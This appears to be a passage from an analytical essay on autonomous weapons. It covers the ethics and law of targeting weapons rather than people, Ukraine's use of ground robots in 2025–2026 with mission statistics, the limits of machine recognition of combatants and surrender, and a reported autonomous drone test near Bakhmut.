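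Umbrello and Wood's argument closely fits Canning's encounter. They say that if the tank crews order the Iraqis to throw down their rifles so that the tanks can drive over the weapons, the Iraqis must obey or become lawful targets again. This supports the warning and the chance to disarm, but it doesn't protect a soldier who refuses. Umbrello and Wood are stricter than Canning about harming crews. If tanks are stranded behind a river with every bridge destroyed and no prospect of rejoining the war, they think that, arguably, an attacker may destroy the tanks only if this doesn't harm the people inside.

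A machine applying this rule would have to judge what the enemy could do to everyone else in the area, which Umbrello and Wood considered beyond current technology. They concluded that commanders must be able to change a weapon's targeting rules as the situation changes. For example, an army has far more of a city's people in its power after capturing the city than during the assault.

### The duty to capture

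Lawyers have disputed a similar question that does not depend on how powerful the machine is. In 2013, Ryan Goodman of New York University argued in the *European Journal of International Law* that the law of war requires soldiers to capture an enemy instead of killing him when killing him is plainly unnecessary and they can capture him without extra risk to themselves. Michael Schmitt, then at the US Naval War College, replied that existing law contains no such general duty. In his view, an enemy fighter remains a lawful target until he surrenders or is otherwise out of the fight.

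Schmitt's view is closer to what armies do. Even if Goodman is right, the duty to capture would seldom apply to human soldiers, because taking a prisoner usually means approaching someone who may shoot. An army that sends a robot risks only a machine, so the duty, if it exists, would apply much more often when an army uses robots than when it uses soldiers.

However, Canning's machine breaks a soldier's rifle without capturing the soldier, who can then find another. Rifles are much easier to replace than trained soldiers. Goodman's duty would support disarming only when disarming keeps the enemy out of the fight roughly as well as killing does. That is plausible for a tank crew whose tank no longer works, but less so for infantry with spare rifles.

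### Aiming at the rifle when its holder will die

*New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (The Register, 2007) describes a loophole in Canning's plan. Canning had quoted an Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who said that attackers could often target a gun, the person holding it, or both, and that "legally there's no difference". A robot could then target an AK-47 without human approval, kill the man holding it and record his death as collateral damage.

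The term "collateral damage" is misleading here. The legal limit on collateral damage protects civilians and their property. An enemy soldier with a rifle is already a lawful target, so his death needs no excuse under the law of war. Canning instead needs to show that the machine did not decide to kill a person, a decision his own rule reserves for humans.

The usual philosophical support for such a claim is the doctrine of double effect, which *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (Sharkey, 2009) traces to Thomas Aquinas. Under the standard version, causing a death you foresee may be permissible if you don't intend it, don't use it as a means to your goal, and have a good enough reason to accept it. The machine has no intentions in the relevant sense, so the test applies to the people who design and launch it. One way to apply it is to ask whether they would consider the mission a failure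 if the soldier survived without his rifle. Canning would not. Unlike a machine that hunts soldiers, his would let a man who had dropped his rifle walk away.

This defence is much weaker when the machine fires on someone who will not let go of his weapon. A burst fired at a rifle held against a man's shoulder will almost certainly hit the man. In 1967, the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined explorers who are trapped in a cave by a fat man stuck in the entrance and use dynamite to get out. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they meant only to blow him to pieces and not to kill him. Someone who programs a machine to shoot at rifles in people's hands is in much the same position.

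Aiming at the weapon matters morally when it gives the holder a real chance to survive, such as through a warning he can understand, enough time to obey it, or a shot through an empty tank's gun barrel. Once those chances have run out, the decision to destroy the rifle is in effect a decision to kill its holder, and by Canning's own principle a human should make it. If the machine makes it instead, the machine might also fall under the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

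Requiring a human at that point would bring back some of the operators Canning wanted to do without, though perhaps not many. If an army had 100 machines, each machine met three soldiers an hour who refused to disarm, and an operator needed two minutes to decide each case, the decisions would take 600 minutes of work an hour. Ten operators could do that, instead of one for each machine. The army would need more operators if many refusals came at once, as they might in a battle, and the machines would need a working radio link, but most of the reduction in operators would remain.

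The Register also objected that an air-defence radar might not distinguish an incoming missile from a crewed jet in time for a human to be consulted. Under Canning's rule the radar wouldn't have to tell them apart, because a jet is also a weapon. That resolves the practical problem, but the machine may kill a pilot whom no human decided to attack.

### Sharkey's criticism

Sharkey doubts that a machine could carry out the plan. *Robots at war* (Sharkey, 2019), an article first published in the winter of 2008, argues that a robot could not pinpoint a weapon without also pinpointing the person using it, or even tell weapons from other things. A child might point her ice cream at a robot to offer it some, and the robot might shoot her. Enemies could also trick robots into killing civilians.

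Whether the first objection holds depends on the weapon being targeted. A robot can locate a radar or an artillery piece without locating a person, and it can hit a tank's tracks or barrel instead of its crew. Sharkey seems to be right about rifles and pistols, unless someone builds the dream machine.

The order of Canning's steps partly answers the ice cream example. If the machine always warns first and then uses non-lethal means, its first mistake will only frighten the child and perhaps hurt her with a burst of heat, and a human who sees the picture can stop the attack. But she may not understand the warning, and if the machine then treats her failure to drop the "weapon" as refusal, the extra steps will only have delayed her death. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) raises the broader worry that measures to manage a weapon's risks might weaken the protection of people in the long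 run. For example, an army that relies on warnings could come to treat anyone who ignores one as a fighter.

Canning proposed dealing with trickery by recording everything, as police cars do at traffic stops. The recordings could show who was to blame, but they wouldn't prevent the machine from killing people.

Recognising the weapon correctly is also not enough. Sharkey's 2009 article mentions children forced to carry empty rifles, which a machine would mistake for a threat. A farmer guarding his animals may carry the same model of rifle as an insurgent, but the farmer's rifle is not a military objective, and Canning's own table would forbid attacking it. Canning and Dabringer criticise Arkin's ethical governor because a machine would struggle to tell an insurgent from a civilian in the same clothes, and because nobody could expect such complex software to be free of bugs. Both criticisms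 also apply to a machine that has to decide whose rifle to destroy.

They apply much less to a machine that attacks only tanks, artillery and other large weapons, and that calls a human before using lethal force against anything a person is holding. In 2012, Sharkey called for a prohibition on autonomous lethal targeting by free-ranging robots. That prohibition might not cover such a machine if it disabled the large weapons without killing their crews.

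## Which soldiers' tasks machines have taken over

The ground robots that Ukraine used in 2025 and 2026 mostly carried ammunition and water, unlike Canning's dream machine. They are the best evidence so far on whether machines can take soldiers out of danger without losing much capability, as Strawser's duty requires. They are much weaker evidence on whether machines can take people out of the decision to attack, because a human operator controlled the robot remotely in nearly every reported case.

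Machines have taken over some parts of a soldier's work almost completely and have barely touched others.

| Task | What machines did in Ukraine | What people on the spot still did |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Carried most loads over the last stretch in some units | Loaded and unloaded, and carried what robots could not |
| Evacuation | Carried all the wounded and dead in one brigade | Got the casualty onto the robot |
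| Observation | Watched much of the front from the air | Watched in fog and snow |
| Attack | Delivered explosives and fired guns under remote control | Went in afterwards to secure the position |
| Holding ground | Covered one position for 45 days, according to the unit | Held nearly everything else |
| Clearing buildings and trenches | Blew up dugouts | Searched them |
| Guarding prisoners | Accepted a few surrenders | Searched, guarded and fed the prisoners |
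| Dealing with civilians | Nothing that Ukraine has reported | All of it |

### Supply and evacuation

Drones have made it very dangerous to move anywhere near the front. Trucks bring supplies only part of the way, so soldiers shift the load to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally carry it on foot. Ground robots have taken over much of this last stretch (Bidochko, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, 2026). The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots handle up to 90% of deliveries. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska puts ground robots' share of all front-line logistics tasks at 80% (cited in Washington Technology, *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault*, 2026). It is unclear whether these percentages refer to trips,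 weight or something else.

The 3rd Assault Brigade also reports that robots now carry out all its evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers from the battlefield. These trips are slow and often fail. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle and sent a robot instead. The trip was about 12 kilometres each way and took 12 hours. The robot survived a hit from a small attack drone and brought the wounded soldier back alive. Another soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach him before a seventh got him out.

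Kryzhanivska says such robots can cost $10,000 to $30,000 each, so the six would have cost $60,000 to $180,000. Six rescue teams on the same ground might have lost far more people than the one they were trying to save. This is the clearest case for Strawser's duty, and few opponents of autonomous weapons would object to it, since the robots attack nobody. Unlike a stretcher team, however, the robots cannot treat a wound during a journey of several hours.

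### What the mission count measures

According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026), ground robots passed 100,000 missions for the year by 20 August. (UGV stands for "unmanned ground vehicle".) By the end of November the total was 203,019, with these monthly figures from the state news agency, in Укрінформ's *Наземні роботизовані комплекси цього року вже виконали понад 200 тисяч завдань* (2026):

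| Month of 2026 | Missions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| June | 16,663 | 555 |
| July | 19,935 | 643 |
| August | 25,136 | 811 |
| September | 28,491 | 950 |
| October | 31,395 | 1,013 |
| November | 31,769 | 1,059 |

The ministry says these are logistics and evacuation missions. In the spring, however, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) described the March total as combat and logistics, so the count may include some attacks. The ministry's figure for November 2025 was just over 2,900. On these numbers, missions increased about elevenfold in a year.

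Some of that increase may only be an increase in reporting. Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* relays the defence minister's statement that the number of units reporting robot missions rose from 117 to 230 in five months. If those figures refer to January and May, the average unit reported about 64 missions in January and 61 in May, so all the growth in that period came from additional units. These units may have just received their first robots, or they may have begun to report missions they were already carrying out. Units have a reason to report missions because they earn points for each confirmed one and spend them on drones, jamming equipment and more robots, according to 24 Канал's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026). Specialists at Brave1, a government defence technology organisation,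 check the missions, which limits false claims but would not stop a unit from splitting one delivery into two.

The ministry describes each mission as lives potentially saved. A soldier might have died making the same trip on foot, but most such trips would not have killed anyone, so the number of missions is not an estimate of lives saved.

Very little of the robots' work is combat. Bidochko reports, using the 3rd Assault Brigade's own figures, that about 95 percent of the brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2 percent are combat. The combat share is probably even lower elsewhere, because this brigade set up a special unit for robot attacks.

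### Watching and holding ground

Ukraine holds much of its front with very few people. Livingstone (2026) found in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that no more than 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres in some sectors. Frontline units often have only 50% to 60% of the troops they should have. Drones, sensors, minefields and artillery make up for part of the shortage.

The best-known case of a robot holding ground is from 2025. The Third Army Corps says that a Droid TW 12.7, a small tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun, stopped every Russian attempt to break through at a key intersection for 45 days. Aerial drones watched the area, and when they confirmed a threat, an operator about 10 kilometres away received a signal and fired the gun by remote control.

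Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the unit responsible, said that the robot did the work of three to six soldiers. According to Nasha Niva, he also said that no Russian fire hit it and that the Russians never realised they were fighting a machine. But during the 45 days, its operators withdrew it every two days for about four hours of maintenance, so it was away roughly 8% of the time and somebody or something else had to cover the position.

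The accounts also conflict. Washington Technology dates the operation to the summer, but Zinkevych said the robot was particularly useful in fog, rain and snow, and it does not snow in eastern Ukraine in summer. He also said aerial drones could not see in such weather, whereas a corps spokesperson described "continuous surveillance" from the air.

All the evidence comes from people with an interest in the robot's success. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* relies on an interview that Zinkevych gave to DevDroid, the manufacturer. ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) relies on the corps's own video and statement. The operation may well have gone much as they describe. If so, a single remote-controlled gun can block an approach while the enemy does not know what to look for. Repeating this would probably be much harder against drone pilots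 who were hunting for the robot.

### Attacking

Zinkevych's unit, NC13, does only combat. Tucha (2026) reports in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* that it carried out more than 60 assaults and special operations with robots in nine months, and 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines. In The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, Reuters reporters who visited the unit describe watching operators in a command centre use handheld controllers to fire a robot's machine gun at a line of trees.

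NC13 also claims to have saved 6,000 lives. Zinkevych says this means robots replaced 6,000 people on strike missions. For example, destroying a dugout might take up to eight soldiers, but the unit sent two exploding robots instead. This counts every soldier who stayed behind as a life saved, although most of them would have survived, and it can count the same soldier many times. The total is also hard to reproduce. Eight people for each of 163 missions makes about 1,300, and eight more for each of the roughly 400 drone strikes the unit reports brings the total to only about 4,500.

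Robots have helped capture positions, but soldiers have had to follow them in. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* describes an assault north of Kharkiv in which the Khartiia brigade used 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of land robots. After a drone nearly destroyed one of the robots, that robot fired its machine gun at the Russian line. Ukraine won and then sent people in to secure the position, where they found dead Russian soldiers.

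In July 2026, an uncrewed boat carried a robot to Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea, where the robot drove ashore and fired at targets. According to Bidochko, its machine gun sat on a remotely operated mount with AI-assisted targeting. This suggests that a person fired the gun, perhaps with software helping to find or follow the target, but it does not establish who selected each target. The account of the landing comes from the brigade that carried it out. The landing shows that an army can put a gun on a hostile shore without risking a crew. Commandos from several units had done more there two years earlier, when they landed, fought, destroyed equipment and withdrew.

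Ukraine went further in September, during an offensive called Operation Vivaldi. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive* describes heavy drones carrying attack robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. After landing, the robots moved autonomously towards assigned targets, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026). If so, software drove the robots but people had already chosen what to attack, so the robots would not count as autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. Tucha reports that the corps retook 176 square kilometres in the offensive and captured at least 250 Russian soldiers, but those figures don't show how much the robots contributed.

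The largest robot assault so far, near Lyman, became public in November 2026. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Russian Telegram channels, whose claims Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* summarises. The Third Army Corps reportedly sent 28 robots:

- Two had automatic grenade launchers.
- Eighteen had two AT4 anti-tank launchers each. An AT4 fires once, so these robots had 36 shots between them.
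- Eight carried explosives to detonate at the Russian positions.

Human operators remotely controlled the 28 armed robots that Ukraine sent at Russian lines, and no Ukrainian infantry took part, according to 24 Канал. Russian sources say they stopped the assault with small attack drones and bombs dropped from the air. They have an obvious reason to claim victory, but Axe, who is sympathetic to the Ukrainian effort, also concludes that the Russian drones won (*Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, 2026). He doesn't expect the defeat to matter much, since Ukraine has tens of thousands more robots in production and a later assault of the same size could succeed.

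Axe may be right about the next attempt, but the defeat still matters for the argument about replacing soldiers. The same drones that make it dangerous for infantry to cross open ground also stopped the robots, but the attackers lost machines instead of people. At Kryzhanivska's prices, all 28 vehicles would cost between $280,000 and $840,000. A commander could reasonably accept that loss for a small chance of success, but could not justify sending a platoon on the same terms. Robots can therefore be worth using even when they are worse at the job than soldiers. Strawser's wording does not quite capture this, because it compares how well each would do the job and leaves out missions that a commander should not give to people at all.

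### Clearing buildings, guarding prisoners and dealing with civilians

The Reuters reporters found that robots struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building as an infantry team can. Robots can blow up a dugout, but this is suitable only if the attacker does not care what is inside. Soldiers searching a house can climb stairs, open doors, notice a family in the cellar, and take documents.

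At least two Russians have surrendered to NC13's robots, but soldiers still have to take charge of prisoners, which includes searching, feeding and protecting them, possibly for years.

Ukraine does not appear to have given robots any work with civilians. Kryzhanivska says that ground robots should not decide for themselves whom to attack, partly because there are children and elderly people near the front, and that Ukrainians oppose letting them do so. Officials told Washington Technology that a soldier must control everything that happens in war. These statements concern ground robots, but some aerial drones have reportedly chosen their own targets.

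### The people behind the machines

One "unmanned" gun may need an operator, a drone crew and a repair team. In the 45-day operation, if people worked eight-hour shifts, the gun alone needed three operators, and the aerial drones needed at least three pilots. With mechanics added, that is more than the three to six soldiers the robot replaced. This comparison somewhat understates the robot's advantage, because aerial drones would also have protected infantry at that intersection, and soldiers who stay in a trench for 45 days need supplies and relief. Still, the robot took people out of danger without clearly reducing the number of people the army needed.

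If each of the 28 robots in the assault near Lyman had its own operator, the attack took about as many people as an infantry platoon, not counting planners and drone crews. Canning makes the same point in describing operators as "welded" to their machines.

Operators are also hard to train. One Ukrainian official told Washington Technology that planning and carrying out an operation is much harder with a ground robot than with an aerial drone, because there are many more obstacles, and that not every drone pilot can do it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026) calls trained operators a "systemic need". Between missions, mechanics in NC13's workshop prepare and modify the vehicles, and a vehicle may need two to four batteries because one does not last long enough. A separate unit of the 3rd Assault Brigade, called NOVA, runs the supply and evacuation robots.

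Even so, an army short of infantry may gain from moving these jobs away from the front. Livingstone reports that the average frontline soldier in Ukraine is 43 to 45 years old. A soldier of that age, or one with an old wound, may find it easier to steer a robot than to run across a field carrying 30 kilograms.

Software could let one person look after several robots, and enemy jamming is another reason to automate them. Hills and vegetation interrupt radio signals to a ground vehicle more than to an aircraft, so 24 Канал suggests control through optical fibre or some use of AI. The operator keeps control of the decision to attack with a fibre cable or with AI that only drives the robot around a crater, but not with AI that selects targets.

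### A third of the infantry

Robots could take over up to a third of the infantry's functions at the front, according to ForUA's *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами*, which draws on a Forbes report from June 2026. The Third Army Corps has a different goal of replacing about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026. Its commander, Andrii Biletskyi, told Reuters that infantry now performs 10% of the tasks it did before aerial drones became a constant threat.

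If "functions" includes carrying supplies and wounded soldiers, machines took over more than a third of them in some units long ago. Replacing a third of the troops is much harder, because one soldier in a trench does several of the jobs in the table above. A robot that brings water to the trench replaces the soldier who used to carry it, but the soldiers in the trench are still needed. Experts at the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, told Forbes that robots cannot hold or clear ground by themselves and will supplement soldiers for the near future.

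President Zelensky wants at least 50,000 ground robots delivered in 2026, and the ministry had contracted more than 22,000 by August. More robots will probably take over most of the remaining supply runs and let commanders attempt more attacks like the one near Lyman. They will not help much with tasks that require soldiers to deal with people at close range. A third of the infantry cannot leave the front until someone or something else does those tasks.

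## Whether machines can recognise who may be attacked

In nearly every reported attack by Ukraine's ground robots, a person decided when to fire. Taking people out of that decision requires a machine that can recognise lawful targets. This can involve three tasks: recognising an object such as a tank, recognising a person's legal status, and weighing civilian harm against military advantage. A machine that does one of these well may be useless at another.

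### A tank, a fighter and a bridge

A tank is relatively easy for a machine to classify because its distinctive shape is nearly enough to establish its legal status, since civilians do not normally drive tanks. Nathan Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, describes most attacks on military vehicles as a fairly simple exercise in object recognition. Mistakes still happen because some anti-tank weapons search for the sound or ground vibration of a heavy vehicle, and a bulldozer or combine harvester can produce something similar. But the soldiers who launch such a weapon can often predict this error by finding out whether anyone is farming or building nearby.

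A fighter without a uniform looks like everyone else, so a better camera can't identify him. His status depends on what he does for an armed group. *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018) explains that people who continuously fight for such a group remain lawful targets even during lulls, while civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Whether a man asleep at home is a lawful target therefore depends on what he does on other days. A civilian directing mortar fire by phone is a lawful target, but a camera shows only a man making a call.

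Carrying a gun doesn't establish that a person may be attacked. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggested that a machine might find enemy soldiers by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This method would find armed people, who are mostly soldiers on a front line that all civilians have left. But in a collapsing state, many civilians carry the same weapons as the fighters. If attackers are in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the law requires them to treat that person as one.

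Weighing civilian harm is harder still, because some of the information a machine would need cannot be observed at the target. Wood gives the example of the Ludendorff Bridge at Remagen, which the Allies needed intact in 1945 to get across the Rhine quickly. So much depended on it that an army could lawfully have accepted more civilian harm in fighting for it than for an ordinary bridge. The two bridges might look alike to a drone, so a commander would have to enter the bridge's military value and update it as the battle went on. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times, argue that putting numbers on such decisions only makes them look precise, because the legal judgment remains qualitative.

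A weapon that holds fire whenever it might harm civilians avoids the need to weigh that harm against military advantage, but it still has to detect the civilians. A camera above a house cannot show a family in the cellar.

### What 95 percent accuracy means

Suppose a town has 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters, and a recogniser correctly classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. It would flag 19 of the 20 fighters as fighters, but also 49 of the 980 civilians. Only 28% of the 68 people flagged would be fighters, so a weapon that attacked everyone flagged would attack more than two civilians for every fighter.

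If *p* is the share of fighters in the population and *a* is the recogniser's accuracy for both fighters and non-fighters, the share of flagged people who are fighters is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)). The table keeps the accuracy at 95% and changes only the number of fighters.

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
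| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 900 | 855 | 5 | 99% |

The same recogniser could therefore be quite reliable in a trench system and disastrous in a market. Buyers who don't know who will be around a weapon can infer little from the manufacturer's accuracy figure about how many civilians it would attack. For 95% of the people flagged in the town to be fighters, the recogniser could wrongly flag only one of the 980 civilians, which means classifying about 99.9% of them correctly.

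A second check helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If another sensor were also right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, both checks would flag about 18 fighters and two or three civilians, so 88% of the people flagged by both would be fighters. Taking a second picture with the same camera helps much less, because software that mistook a woman's broom for a rifle in the first picture will probably make the same mistake in the second.

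Human observers face the same arithmetic. But they may also know things that no picture shows, such as which house an informant named.

### How reliable machine perception is

In 2015, Sparrow considered perception, rather than reasoning, the main obstacle for robots. He wrote that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time across a range of environments, and that battlefield smoke, fog and changing light would make this harder. He thought finding one kind of object, such as a battle tank, was much more manageable.

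Computer vision has improved since then, and Wood argues that combining several kinds of sensor, such as radar, microphones and thermal cameras, can greatly reduce mistaken attacks on civilian objects. That is plausible for vehicles, which have an engine sound and a heat signature as well as a shape. The extra sensors help less with people, because a fighter and a civilian give off the same heat.

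A drone's software also has to classify the same person correctly many times, because the camera takes many pictures of them. Suppose the software wrongly classifies a civilian as a fighter in 1% of pictures and the drone attacks at the first match. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match in 50 pictures would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Requiring several matches in a row would reduce this risk, but the drone would then miss more real fighters.

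### The legal test of surrender

Surrender changes a soldier's legal status while his face, uniform and location stay the same. Buchan surveyed treaties and military manuals and concluded that a surrender on land is valid if it passes three tests:

1. The people surrendering have done something that clearly shows they no longer intend to fight.
2. The other side can reasonably be expected to notice this in the circumstances.
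3. The people surrendering submit unconditionally to the other side's authority.

The treaties say little about which acts pass the first test. Many manuals accept laying down weapons and raising one's hands, but they disagree about the white flag. Belgium, Cameroon and France treat it as a sign of surrender, the United States says it signals only a wish to negotiate, and the British manual says both. Confusion over the flag can be deadly. At Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands war, enemy fire killed a British lieutenant and two soldiers who had gone forward after some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. The shots may have come from other Argentines who had not seen it.

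Retreating troops have not surrendered, so they may still be attacked. The Pentagon defended American attacks on retreating Iraqi troops in 1991 by citing the US Marines who defeated two Chinese armies while retreating in Korea in 1950. An attacker generally does not have to offer the enemy a chance to surrender. One exception is people who parachute from an aircraft in distress, who must get that chance once they land. In civil wars, human rights law may also require an offer where the government controls the situation, but courts disagree.

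The second test protects attackers who could not have known that an enemy was surrendering. In 1991, American tanks with plough blades filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had tried to surrender. The Pentagon replied that soldiers can hardly communicate or receive a surrender in the middle of an assault. Attackers still have to make a reasonable effort to notice one. Buchan suggests that a commander who has the enemy pinned down might have to check through night-vision goggles or binoculars if they are at hand.

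To pass the third test, people who surrender must keep obeying reasonable orders, such as to kneel or stand still. The other side must then hold fire but does not have to take them prisoner, so a drone's inability to guard prisoners does not justify killing people who surrender. In Iraq, two insurgents got out of a truck and tried to surrender to an Apache helicopter. An American military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. Buchan agrees with the historian Adam Roberts that this advice was wrong.

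### Why surrender is hard for a machine

Sparrow argues that to recognise surrender, a machine has to recognise what people are doing as well as what they are. Identifying an enemy soldier is easier than noticing that he has dropped his rifle, left cover and put his hands up. The signs also differ between countries and between kinds of unit, so the machine has to work out what the soldier intends. In Sparrow's account, someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting, to have the enemy see this, and to make it so obvious that failing to see it would be unreasonable.

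Deception makes surrender much harder to recognise. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is perfidy, a war crime, but soldiers have a strong incentive to do it if a machine always accepts their surrender. They could raise their hands whenever a drone came over and pick up their rifles when it left. If engineers made the drone accept fewer surrenders, it would sometimes kill people who were really surrendering. Problems remain even when soldiers surrender honestly. If a drone accepts a surrender and no soldiers come to take the prisoners, Sparrow thinks the prisoners may rejoin the war after a reasonable time. Armies might then start treating every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he says would be disastrous.

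How reliable the machine must be is a moral question. Sparrow offers three standards: as good as soldiers actually are, as good as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or nearly perfect. The lowest standard suits someone who only wants fewer wrongful deaths. The middle one suits someone who thinks an army owes a surrendering enemy the same care whether it sends a robot or a person. The highest seems too strict if it would rule out a machine that made far fewer mistakes than careful soldiers.

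Surrender is also easier to recognise when it involves vehicles. A tank crew that wants to surrender typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the tank. A submarine surfaces, and its crew comes out on deck. A machine could plausibly learn to recognise both. Surrender by aircraft is less clear. Sparrow says pilots have no widely agreed way to do it, but according to the Red Cross commentary that Wood cites, they can waggle the aircraft's wings.

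Sparrow also considers a radio beacon that would signal any autonomous weapon to hold fire. Ships and tanks could carry one, but it is hard to imagine every infantryman or insurgent having one. Soldiers who lost theirs could surrender to a machine only if it also recognised the usual signs.

Sparrow thinks the length of time a weapon operates between launch and impact matters most. He describes a weapon as on a tight leash when it travels quickly towards one of a few targets that its user is already watching, so the user can check for surrender before launching it. A heavy torpedo may take up to about 40 minutes to reach a distant ship, and if the ship surrenders in that time, Sparrow considers its destruction a tragedy but not a crime. A weapon on a long leash, such as an underwater vehicle that hunts all military ships in a region, may search a wide area for anything that fits its target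 profile. When it strikes a ship, nobody has checked whether that crew has surrendered.

The risk that an attack hits someone who has surrendered is roughly the chance that the target surrenders before the attack lands, multiplied by the chance that the weapon fails to recognise it. If one target in 10,000 surrenders during a torpedo's run, a torpedo that can't recognise surrender at all will hit a surrendered crew once in 10,000 attacks. If a drone searches a collapsing front where one soldier in 20 is trying to surrender, and it misses one surrender in five, it will attack a surrendering soldier in one encounter in 100. So a weapon that recognises surrender fairly well can be far more dangerous to people who surrender than one that can't recognise it at all, if it is used where surrender is more common.

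An attack may be unjustified even when the risk is low. Sparrow suggests that an attacker might owe precautions to each person in danger, in which case an acceptable average risk would not be enough. The law also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and using a weapon that ignores surrender comes close to doing so. Sparrow is undecided about weapons under loose human control.

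### Wood's reply to the critics

Wood thinks that critics such as Sparrow misunderstand the legal duty of distinction. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The duty applies to attacks, and it binds the people who carry them out. Bombs and rifles cannot distinguish anyone from anyone, and they are legal.
2. A weapon with poor recognition is therefore unlawful only where its likely errors would make the attack unlawful.
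3. Soldiers who surrender must express this clearly, so a machine needs to recognise certain gestures, not read minds.
4. The law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. A pilot need not notice a wounded man whom an infantryman in the same trench would see.
5. Where fighters wear no uniform, a machine can hold fire until someone uses a weapon against friendly forces or protected people.

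The first two steps are convincing. An autonomous weapon that can't recognise a civilian may still be lawful against submarines, and Sparrow himself accepts its use there. Anyone who wants to ban all autonomous weapons therefore needs an argument that doesn't rely on the principle of distinction.

Wood's evidence for the third step is thin. He writes that machines can reliably recognise gestures of surrender and that some existing systems already do, but his footnote cites only claims about South Korean sentry systems. Recognising surrender is much easier for a fixed gun that speaks to an intruder at a closed border than for a drone over a smoky trench. For the claim that machines can recognise uniforms, he cites a think-tank report from 2016 and a law article from 2020, neither of which shows how a current drone performs in combat.

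The fourth step could reward an army for buying weapons with poor sensors, since the less they detect, the less the army has to notice. Wood answers that soldiers also have a duty to find out as much as they reasonably can, and that a weapon's limits restrict where they may use it. He adds in another footnote that autonomous weapons arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, because the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. He makes an exception where the way an army uses the weapons removes the problem, as with a single strike. For weapons that hunt people over a period of time, this concedes much of what the critics wanted.

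Wood has also made the machine's task easier by narrowing his view of who is out of the fight. In an earlier article, he and Umbrello suggested that soldiers who could not harm a tank or a drone might be in its owner's power and so legally protected. Wood now considers that view "arguably incorrect", because enemies who are neither detained nor incapacitated can always choose to go on fighting. Buchan, however, accepts that someone can be in the enemy's power without being in custody.

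Wood's fifth step avoids many of the errors in the example of the town, because few civilians ever point a weapon at anyone. But the machine would ignore lookouts and people laying bombs, as Wood acknowledges. It would also have to recognise what someone is doing with a weapon, and to whom, which is the same kind of problem as recognising surrender.

Wood tests his view on an imaginary enemy headquarters in a city. Five to ten civilians usually work inside, and he assumes the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small autonomous drone with a gun would kill all the soldiers. It would also kill three to five civilians, because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the drone attack would be lawful, and that bombing the building would be illegal if the drone were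 available.

If those are the only two choices, it is hard to prefer the bomb. But the example leaves out a similar drone with a remote operator, who might recognise a mop. The duty to take precautions would favour that drone if the radio link worked. The example is also hard to reconcile with Wood's footnote about survivors. His drone is expected to kill every soldier in the building, but unlike a bomb it kills them one at a time, so some would have time to raise their hands.

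### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, described a test from the middle of 2024. *Autonomous Lethal Drones* (Sari), citing a *New Scientist* report, recounts that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut. They flew to a defined zone, where AI software on board searched for targets, identified them and attacked. The drones had no data link and sent back no video. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that they killed at least two combatants, and quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

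Kokhanovskyy is the only source, and nobody has independently confirmed his account. Sari finds parts of it odd because an army normally tests a weapon to collect data, yet here people could only inspect the damage once they reached the area. Drones without explosives would also have been enough to test navigation and target-finding.

If the account is true, the test shows that drones could find and kill people without an operator, but not that they could tell who may be attacked. Without video, nobody knows whether the software recognised soldiers or targeted anything warm that moved, or whether anyone tried to surrender.

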